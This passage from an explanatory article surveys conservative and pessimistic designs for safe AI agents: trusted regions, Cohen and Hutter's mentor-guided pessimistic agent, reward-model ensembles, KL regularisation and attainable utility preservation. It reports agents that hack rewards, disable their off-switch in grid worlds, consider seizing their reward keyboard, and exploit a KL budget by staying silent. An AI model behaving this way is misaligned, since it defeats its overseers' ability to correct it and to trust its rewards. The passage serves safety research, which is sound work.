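- the agent knows how noisy its rewards are and how many steps T it will take.

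The algorithm sets a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, the natural logarithm of T. The agent always abstains outside this region. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 the loss from a single mistake inside the region is at most about 14, which is bad but small compared with a million steps.

The algorithm then divides the region into small cubes, or bins, and records the average reward from committing in each one. The agent keeps committing in a bin until the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the bin could explain it, and then abstains there permanently.

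SafeOpt tests only actions that the evidence indicates are safe, whereas this agent commits to any action within the radius that hasn't been ruled out. The trusted region is therefore one where mistakes are tolerable, and the agent should expect to make some.

Apart from the cost of abstaining outside the radius, Liaw and Plaut prove that regret grows roughly as T raised to the power (n+1)/(n+2). This is slower than T, but how much slower depends heavily on n:

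| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of regret | T^(2/3) | T^(11/12) |
| Regret after a million steps | 10,000 | about 316,000 |
| Average loss per step by then | 0.01 | about 0.32 |
| Steps needed for an average loss of 0.01 | a million | 10^24 |
| Bins in the trusted region for a million steps | about 2,800 | about 6 × 10^16 |

The regret figures leave out constants and a factor of (ln T)^(n+1), so they show the trend but don't predict actual regret. Even for n = 1, that factor is about 190 after a million steps, which makes the bound useless for a run of that length unless the constants are small.

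The bin counts explain the trend. With one dimension and a million steps, an average bin gets hundreds of visits. With ten dimensions, almost every situation falls in a bin that the agent has never visited, unless the situations cluster tightly. No evidence has ruled that bin out, so the agent commits, protected only by the assumption that nothing inside the radius can be too harmful.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution has limits. Suppose every situation lies at distance 1,000, the agent has 1,000 steps and L = 1. Committing might always gain 1 or always lose 999. An agent that commits once loses 999 in the bad case, and one that never commits misses out on 1,000 in the good case. This is a form of the Heaven or Hell problem, and no algorithm can do well in both cases. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in every sense. The model has no permanent traps,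 so an agent with enough steps left could make up for any loss.

### What "similar" means for a molecule, a program or a strategy

There is an obvious way to measure the distance between two temperatures or two controller settings, but not between two molecules. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet people drink ethanol, while a small amount of methanol can cause blindness. Deleting one dot from a Unix command can change its target from the current folder to the whole disk. A state might move its troops ten kilometres closer to a rival's border without provoking a response, then start a war by moving them one kilometre more.

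A designer could choose a better measure of distance. Two deletion commands look very different if the measure compares the files they remove instead of their text. But a designer would choose that measure only after realising that removing files is the danger. In general, a distance measure is useful if safety changes slowly as distance grows, and finding such a measure requires knowing what makes actions safe. These methods therefore rely on the supervisor's expertise for the distance and the kernel, and that expertise has the same gaps as before. If the owner of the coffee robot compared camera images pixel by pixel, for instance, a counter with a small vase on it would look very much like an empty one.

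Having many dimensions is also a problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe their algorithm as mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems, partly because it is hard to choose a suitable kernel for high-dimensional ones. The drone had only two settings, while describing a molecule or a program takes far more numbers.

Even when the distance is right, safety may change abruptly. Suppose a second reaction starts in the reactor at 87 °C and raises the pressure by 15 bar within a tenth of a degree. The agent's measurements at 80 and 85 °C showed no sign of this, and it has already certified every temperature up to 88.5 °C as safe because it relied on the chemist's mistaken figure of 2 bar per degree.

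A correct constant would have been at least 150 bar per degree. It would have limited the agent's first step from 80 °C to about 0.07 degrees, and the agent would have needed more than a hundred tests to approach 87 °C. If the pressure jumped instantly, no finite constant would be correct. Turchetta and colleagues write that without prior knowledge it is impossible to ensure that every visited state is safe, and they give a discontinuous safety function as an example.

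Finally, the best action may lie in a safe region separate from the starting point, and Sui and colleagues say that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find it there. This follows from the distance rule. The margin shrinks by at most L per unit of distance, so the nearest unsafe action is at least margin ÷ L away, and the rule never allows a longer step. As the agent approaches the edge of its region, the margin falls towards zero, and so does the length of the permitted step. The agent can go around an unsafe area if a safe path exists, but it can never jump across one. Two different catalysts may have no path between them, because there is nothing halfway between them to test.

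Where an agent can safely explore depends partly on which variables it can change, as mixtures of methane and air show. At ordinary temperature and pressure, the mixture can explode when it contains roughly 5% to 15% methane, but not when it contains much less or much more. An agent that starts at 1% and varies only the share of methane can never safely reach 30%. Engineers routinely avoid the explosive range by flushing the air out with nitrogen before they let the methane in. Varying nitrogen as well connects the two safe regions, but the agent can take that route only if somebody has included nitrogen among the variables it may change.

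## Planning for the worst plausible case

The chemist's agent accepted her claim that the pressure could change by at most 2 bar per degree, and every temperature it certified depended on that figure. An agent relies less on any single belief if it keeps many rival accounts of how the reactor might work and judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible account predicts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) develops this idea in full for an agent with unlimited computing power.

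### The pessimistic agent

The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the agent's surroundings. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. The agent gives each model a weight, its degree of belief in that model, and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of models that predicted well and lower the rest.

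A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent ranks its models by weight, meaning how strongly it believes each one, and selects from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It then calculates each policy's expected future reward under each selected model and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Suppose the chemist's agent can use either a familiar catalyst or a new one, and has three world-models:

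| World-model | Weight | Value of the familiar catalyst | Value of the new catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new catalyst is much better | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new catalyst is slightly better | 27% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The new catalyst wrecks the reactor | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averages over its models expects about 0.82 from the new catalyst and uses it. An agent that plans for the worst case with β = 0.95 considers only the first two models, which hold 97% of its belief. The worst case for the new catalyst is then 0.7, so this agent uses it too. With β = 0.99, the agent also has to include the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it stays with the familiar catalyst.

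An agent like this would never learn whether the new catalyst works, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent also keeps weighted hypotheses about what the mentor would do. At each step it draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor decide if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

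In the example, suppose β is 0.99, the agent is sure that the chemist would use the new catalyst, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws the first model, the chemist's advantage is 0.3 and the agent asks 15% of the time. If it draws the second, the advantage is 0.1 and it asks 5% of the time. Overall, it asks about 12% of the time. Once the chemist has used the new catalyst safely, the third model loses its weight and the agent can use the catalyst without her. If the agent instead learns that she always uses the familiar one, it stops asking, and nobody tries the new catalyst.

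Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. This is consistent with the "Try Everything" lemma because the agent only has to match its mentor, not the best possible policy. The proof does not bound how long the agent takes to catch up.

### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

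The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Call such an event E. It can be anything that a program could recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the record of the agent's observations, rewards and actions. The bound also uses these symbols:

- μ is the true world-model, and w(μ) is the weight the agent gives it at the start.
- μ_E is a twin of μ. It matches μ exactly until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever.
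- c_E is the starting weight of the twin divided by w(μ).

With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the agent will never, in its whole lifetime, be the one to make E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor will have chosen the action that first caused it.

The proof relies on μ and its twin, μ_E, making identical predictions until E happens. No evidence before then can change the ratio between their weights. The models outside the agent's chosen set have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so the twin must be in the set as long as its weight is at least 1 − β. While the twin is in the set, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

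The twin can leave the set only if misleading evidence drives down the true model's weight, and the twin's weight with it. This is unlikely because, under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a share in a fair market. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of rising k-fold, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting for that rise.

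Now suppose w(μ) = 0.01, c_E = 0.001, and the chemist will tolerate a 1% chance of failure. The twin starts with a weight of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. There is at most a 1% chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of that, or one in ten million. The set must still include the twin at that lower weight, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a large negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

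Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions, so that the agent learns about the world before it acts alone. If this raises w(μ) to 0.5, the required β falls to 0.999995, which lets the agent ignore fifty times as much of its belief. More experience helps little after that, because even a thousand uneventful runs under the chemist are equally good evidence for the truth and for its twin. Until E happens, c_E stays at 0.001, so β would have to be about 0.99999 even if w(μ) came close to 1.

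The value of 0.001 is also generous. A common starting belief in this kind of theory halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it, so 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits. If describing E took a hundred extra bits, β would have to be within about 4 × 10^−33 of 1, even with w(μ) at 0.5. The twin may need fewer bits than expected, because its description can reuse concepts already in the true model, but the chemist still cannot calculate c_E for a danger she cannot describe.

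### What a supervisor gains and gives up

To set β, the supervisor needs to estimate how complicated the worst outcomes are to describe, but she doesn't have to name them. The guarantee covers even disasters that nobody would recognise at the time. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan herself, which is less demanding than having to spot one in order to veto it. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may reliably avoid such plans even if they can't reliably spot them, because some routes to disaster are too complicated for a person to stumble on.

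Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose human operators type in the rewards. The agent might think that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent has a reason to take over the keyboard to test which is true. A pessimistic agent that still considers the first model plausible would expect low reward from a takeover in the worst case, because it would displease the operators. They offer this argument as motivation and do not claim to have proved it.

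Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" in a forum summary that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (posted as michaelcohen, 2020). It would have to weigh every world-model that a program could run within the set limits. A smaller collection of models would be easier to handle, but the theorem requires the true model to be in the collection, and a small one will probably leave it out.

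For the bound to be useful, the agent must include the true model in its collection and give it more than a tiny weight. In Plaut and colleagues' example of 10,000 coin tosses, an agent that considered every sequence of results equally likely would give the right one a weight of 1 in 2^10,000, which is too small for any practical value of β to produce a useful bound.

The proof also holds whether or not E is bad. A β high enough to stop the agent from causing the first explosion will also stop it from making the first cure, if the cure is as simple to describe. E can even be trivial, such as the agent's thousandth action. Every action available at that step causes E, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to ask the mentor to take the step instead. The agent can't tell a harmless new event from a catastrophic one and relies on the mentor to do so, but she may not be able to either when the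 event is beyond her expertise.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent causing E again once the mentor has caused it. E has to happen at the moment of the action, so to cover an organism that causes an outbreak a year after its release, E would have to be defined as "taking an action that will probably lead to an outbreak". This definition is valid, but michaelcohen notes that recognising such an action may take more computation than recognising the outbreak itself.

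### The mentor who flips a coin

As β approaches 1, the agent becomes less and less likely to take an action that its mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the set limits. But it need not become a copy of her, because it can still use her own actions better than she does.

Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½, so the mentor averages ¾. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An observer would eventually be 99% certain that the agent was not flipping a fair coin.

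This is because the agent must do at least as well as the mentor from every late step onward, and it doesn't choose at random. Suppose each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less to the agent. If the agent chooses tails and then alternates between heads and tails, its value from that first tails onward is only about 0.74, because the smaller reward comes first. It has to choose heads more often to reach 0.75.

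The example shows that pessimism differs from imitation, but it doesn't show the agent discovering anything, since the mentor already chose heads half the time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will almost always choose heads.

For harder tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. Their suspicion is plausible at 99%, but the worked example needed a threshold of 99.99999%. In his post, michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah similarly doubts that a method that uses no knowledge of human values can both exclude every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

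Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental evidence on this trade-off in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They study a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead follows whichever member predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may greatly overestimate it.

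They tested the guardrail on a simulated row of ten slot machines that exploded if a payout was too high, so reward conflicted with safety. Each run lasted at most 25 steps. When the guardrail considered even rather implausible theories, it blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died and earned little. When it considered only the most likely theories, explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The problem had only 1,024 candidate theories, one of which was certain to be true.

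### Conservative concepts

The mathematics of the pessimistic agent came from reversing that of an earlier optimistic agent, which explored by planning for the best plausible case. The aim of building deliberately conservative systems goes back at least to Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that includes "conservative concepts" among its eight topics.

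Suppose engineers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also allow absurdly small screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest rule allows only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot copy exactly, so it would make nothing. Taylor et al. want a concept between these extremes that leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

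They admit they don't know how to define such a concept, or whether it has a natural definition. Training on more counterexamples helps less than one might expect, because a system searching for the cheapest object that passes the test will find odd cases that no example covered. They suggest counting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. One existing type of learning algorithm works this way, keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, answering only when they all agree, and otherwise asking a person. Like the pessimistic agent, it needs a correct hypothesis in its set, and at the time researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses.

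A conservative concept helps when someone wants another ordinary screwdriver, but it's much less useful to the chemist, who wants a catalyst unlike any she has seen.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can train several models and compare them, since they cannot weigh every possible world-model. They mostly do this with reward models, neural networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. A language model optimised against a single reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. When one reward model overrates an answer, others that make different mistakes may not.

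Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are versions or approximations of one formula. For scores r, the combined score is

−t × ln(average of e^(−r/t)),

where a smaller t means more pessimism. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it 0. As t grows very large, the formula approaches the mean, 0.8. At t = 0.5 it gives about 0.59, at t = 0.1 about 0.16, and as t approaches zero it approaches the minimum, 0. A third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It approximates the formula well when t is large, but when t is small it can produce a score below that of every model in the ensemble.

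Taking the minimum is the nearest equivalent to Cohen and Hutter's rule. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this prevents reward hacking as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward, though it can reduce performance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the same minimum in a method that learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

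The measured benefits of ensembles are modest. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and let up to five automated judges pick one. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems. Choosing by the average of five judges' scores raised this to 10.0%, and choosing by the lowest of the five scores raised it to 10.8%. The difference between those two methods could easily be due to chance. Using five judges clearly reduced how far the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers.

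The judges make similar mistakes, which limits what an ensemble can do. If J judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 1.8.

When all the judges make the same mistake, nobody can detect it from their scores. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and every judge overrates it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, and even the lowest is 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Judges trained on similar data are most likely to share errors on answers unlike anything in that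 data.

A pessimistic estimate can also come from a single reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score as a penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they let a language model write up to 512 answers per problem and kept the one with the highest score. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

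Yu and colleagues also tried the penalty, which they had trained only on GSM8K, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of different reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy there:

| How the answer was chosen | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On unfamiliar tasks, then, it was best to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical-looking answer. That protects against a judge who doesn't know enough to evaluate the answers, but it would also miss a correct answer that looked strange, as move 37 did.

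For every event simple enough to fall within the scope of Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the agent's set of world-models includes one that matches the truth except that the event leads to disaster. Five networks trained on the same ratings come with no such guarantee, and there may not be even one among them that predicts a bad result from a new catalyst. michaelcohen suggests filling this gap with an adversary, a program that searches for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will turn out badly.

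## Penalising departure from trusted behaviour

Designers can penalise an agent for behaving differently from a policy that people trust, even if they cannot list the ways a plan might fail. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Researchers call this method KL regularisation.

### The price of an unusual action

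Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, and b(a) for its probability under the trusted policy, also called the base policy. The divergence, summed over all actions, is

KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / b(a)),

and the agent maximises

expected reward − k × KL,

where a larger k makes departures more expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers typically add this penalty when they train a language model against a reward model, as a guard against reward hacking. The base policy is often an earlier version of the same language model.

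Suppose the chemist trusts a policy that uses the familiar catalyst 99% of the time and a new one 1% of the time. Her agent expects a reward of 0.6 from the familiar catalyst and 0.9 from the new one, and k is 0.1.

| Policy | Use of the new catalyst | Expected reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the trusted policy | 1% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best compromise | 16.9% | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
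| Always use the new catalyst | 100% | 0.90 | 4.61 | 0.44 |

The compromise follows from a general rule that *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses to explain reward hacking. Under the best policy, each action's probability is its base probability times e^(reward/k), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here the odds of using the new catalyst rise about twentyfold, from 1:99 to roughly 1:5.

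If an action has a base probability of zero, its probability stays at zero however high its reward. Other measures of distance don't guarantee this. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. A limit of 10% would let an agent do something disastrous one time in ten, even if the trusted policy never did it.

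Actions that are merely rare incur a smaller penalty, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of their rarity. Always taking an action with a base probability of 1% gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. If the base probability is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, only three times as much.

The KL penalty also doesn't depend on whether the action is good. If a human-like Go policy played move 37 one time in 10,000, the penalty for that move would be 9.2 nats, the same as for an equally rare blunder. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for models that learn from automatic checks. Suppose a check accepts two answers, one of which is wrong. The training record looks the same whichever answer is wrong, so an adjustment that suppresses the wrong answer in one case suppresses the right answer in the other. A KL penalty cannot resolve this,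 because it uses only the policy and the check. The paper shows that auditing some of the accepted answers can resolve it.

The penalty can also make a model less accurate. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a heavier penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers when training would otherwise have improved that mix. Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that such models can move far from where they started.

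### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Developers don't have a person's policy as a list of probabilities, so they train a model to predict what people would do and use that as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution undermines the guarantee. If the chemist would never open a certain valve, the penalty for opening it under her actual policy is infinite. A predictor trained on her behaviour for a while might still assign that action a probability of one in a thousand, which makes the penalty only 6.9 nats.

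The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor has to be uncertain about what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor that covers every hypothesis a program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. They use the same technique as in the proof of the theorem about the pessimistic agent.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the chemist behaves. It has a twin that matches it until some event E first happens, and from then on takes whatever actions earn the agent nearly maximal reward.
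2. As in that theorem, no evidence from before E can separate the two.
3. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, the twin keeps 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. After E, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's belief.
4. An agent that now acts as the twins predict pays at most Δ × ln 2 nats in total, for the rest of its life.

With Δ = 20, the predictor initially assigns the twins a probability of about one in a million, and the total penalty is at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent continues. Most of the penalty comes at the start, because each strange action is evidence for the twins and so raises the probability the predictor assigns to the next one.

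Such twins gave the pessimistic agent a reason for caution, but here they let the agent behave recklessly for only a small penalty. More training data hardly helps, because Δ depends on how simple E is to describe, and simple events keep happening for the first time. The agent can imitate people until such an event occurs, then use its budget to behave recklessly.

The theorem shows that there is a policy that earns nearly maximal reward and incurs only a small penalty. It doesn't show that training will find this policy, or that such a policy must be harmful. On the question of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work arguing that maximising an imperfect reward tends to have bad outcomes. The ideal predictor is also impossible to build, so they looked for the same effect in a real language model.

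### The silent teacher

The agent in their experiment played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and was the base policy for the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat, but either the high reward from some strategy far outweighed it or the agent never learned anything. They then set a strict limit on the agent's KL divergence over the whole conversation. The limit was 20 nats for three agents and 10 for four others, though the researchers discarded one of those four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

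The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The agents allowed 20 nats of departure from Mixtral's predictions used many of them on the first few silences and very few afterwards, since Mixtral was by then predicting more silence. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. The agents allowed 10 nats used almost all of them trying to reach the same pattern and succeeded only part of the time.

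Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher:

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Untrained Mixtral | 84.7% |
| Untrained Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Untrained Mixtral | 88.7% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents | 82.3% |

An agent that always does something the base policy does about once in 22,000 conversations diverges from that policy by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but moved further than that from the people it was meant to resemble.

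The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget. Although this halved the allowance per token, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Developers who track only the average penalty per token could easily miss a change like this.

A silent teacher is a mild failure, and it earned its reward through a quirk of the classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether nearly maximal reward leads to dangerous behaviour. It does support the proof's most important step, that an agent can, with little penalty, push a predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce.

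### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues describe ordinary KL regularisation as the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and propose replacing "wouldn't" with "mightn't". Their predictor keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses about the chemist give the new catalyst probabilities of 0, 5% and 20%, and give the familiar catalyst the rest. An ordinary predictor averages these to about 8% for the new catalyst, so an agent that always uses it incurs a penalty of only 2.5 nats. The pessimistic predictor gives each catalyst the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it, which is 0 for the new one and 80% for the familiar one. The remaining 20% is assigned to neither catalyst, and the agent can use it to ask the chemist.

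If the set contains the true description of the chemist's behaviour, the pessimistic predictor never assigns an action more probability than she would. An agent that stays within some KL distance of the predictor is therefore also within that distance of the chemist, so it never takes an action that she would never take.

Nobody has tested this on a language model, because nobody knows how to compute the predictor efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes another way to discourage novelty. The agent assigns some probability to rewards far below any it has seen, so after a long run of high rewards, trying a new scheme risks a large loss.

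Both versions of the rule become harder to apply when the agent knows more than the person it resembles. In a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replies that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third thinks rewards can be extrapolated further than normal behaviour. For example, people would gladly reward an agent for curing malaria, even if they would not have taken some of the steps themselves.

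The third reader makes a good point, but the reward comes only after the agent has acted, as with Silver and Sutton's measured rewards. Another weakness of the stricter rule is that it assumes the person avoids the bad outcome. A chemist who doesn't know that a catalyst is explosive might well try it, and the rule would then allow the agent to try it too.

### Keeping other goals within reach

A penalty on unusual actions discourages harmless ones along with harmful ones. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced AUP in *Conservative Agency*, observing that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended, even if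 they specified the wrong one.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the future reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the coffee robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Reaching straight across the counter would knock over the vase and reduce one of them to 4, which costs λ × 6/20, or 0.3λ. If this shortcut earned 0.1 more for the coffee, a robot with λ above one third would reach around the vase, without anyone having told it that vases matter.

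The formula penalises gains as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent whose owner was about to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on would leave it better able to achieve almost every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with 30 random goals. A standard agent pushed a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world avoided side effects in all five worlds. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. So did a version that learned without a model, because it looked only one step ahead.

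A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in a game with billions of possible states, using a single auxiliary goal that the system learned from random exploration. On four tasks, AUP caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of the side effects that a standard agent caused. It earned 11% more reward than the standard agent on the fourth task but less on the third.

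AUP helps a supervisor who cannot say which side effects would be bad, but the agent still has to predict what its actions will do. It can make serious mistakes while learning to predict them, and it may have no good prediction for an untried catalyst. AUP also penalises large changes whether or not they are welcome, so a cure that opened up many new possibilities could be penalised as heavily as an accident that closed them off.

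### Letting failures set the penalty

The designer of an AUP agent also has to choose λ. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, their agent stopped moving. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set λ instead. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works like this:

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness, U. One of the candidates is always a fallback action, a default believed safe.
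2. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score every candidate. Each may look at a different concern, such as honesty or physical harm.
3. For each candidate, the system adds up how far each overseer's score is from the score that overseer gave the fallback. The total is Δ.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.
5. The system observes the loss, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and at most 1, and replaces λ with λ + η(loss − α). Here α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly λ changes.

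The chemist's agent might face these choices:

| Action | U | Overseers' scores | Δ | U − λΔ at λ = 0.2 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (the fallback) | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Familiar catalyst | 6 | 9, 8, 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 2 |
| New catalyst | 9 | 6, 4, 8 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | −27 |

As λ rises, the agent switches from the new catalyst to the familiar one and then to stopping. The overseers don't have to agree about what is best. But an overseer that rated the new catalyst safer than stopping would also add to Δ, so the agent is penalised for favourable ratings of a new action as much as for unfavourable ones.

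Suppose α is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one failure, so λ holds steady when one step in 20 fails, which is the 5% the designer asked for.

This update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which adjusts decisions directly and makes no assumption about how situations arise. Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ, and λ* a value at which the agent always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback never causes a loss, so λ cannot climb much past λ*. It follows that the total loss over T steps is at most

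αT + (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1.

In the example, λ* is 3. If λ starts at 0, the bound allows 31 failures on top of the 5%. That makes little difference over 10,000 steps, where the limit is 531 failures, or 5.3%, but over the first 100 steps the limit is 36.

One of the two main tests used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals and record 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the usefulness of each action, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations in each action. The fallback was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. Each setting was run ten times in each of two games, with 100 steps per run, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

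| Game and setting | Violation rate | Reward | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*: always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | – |
| Target 5% | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 0.82 ± 0.38 |
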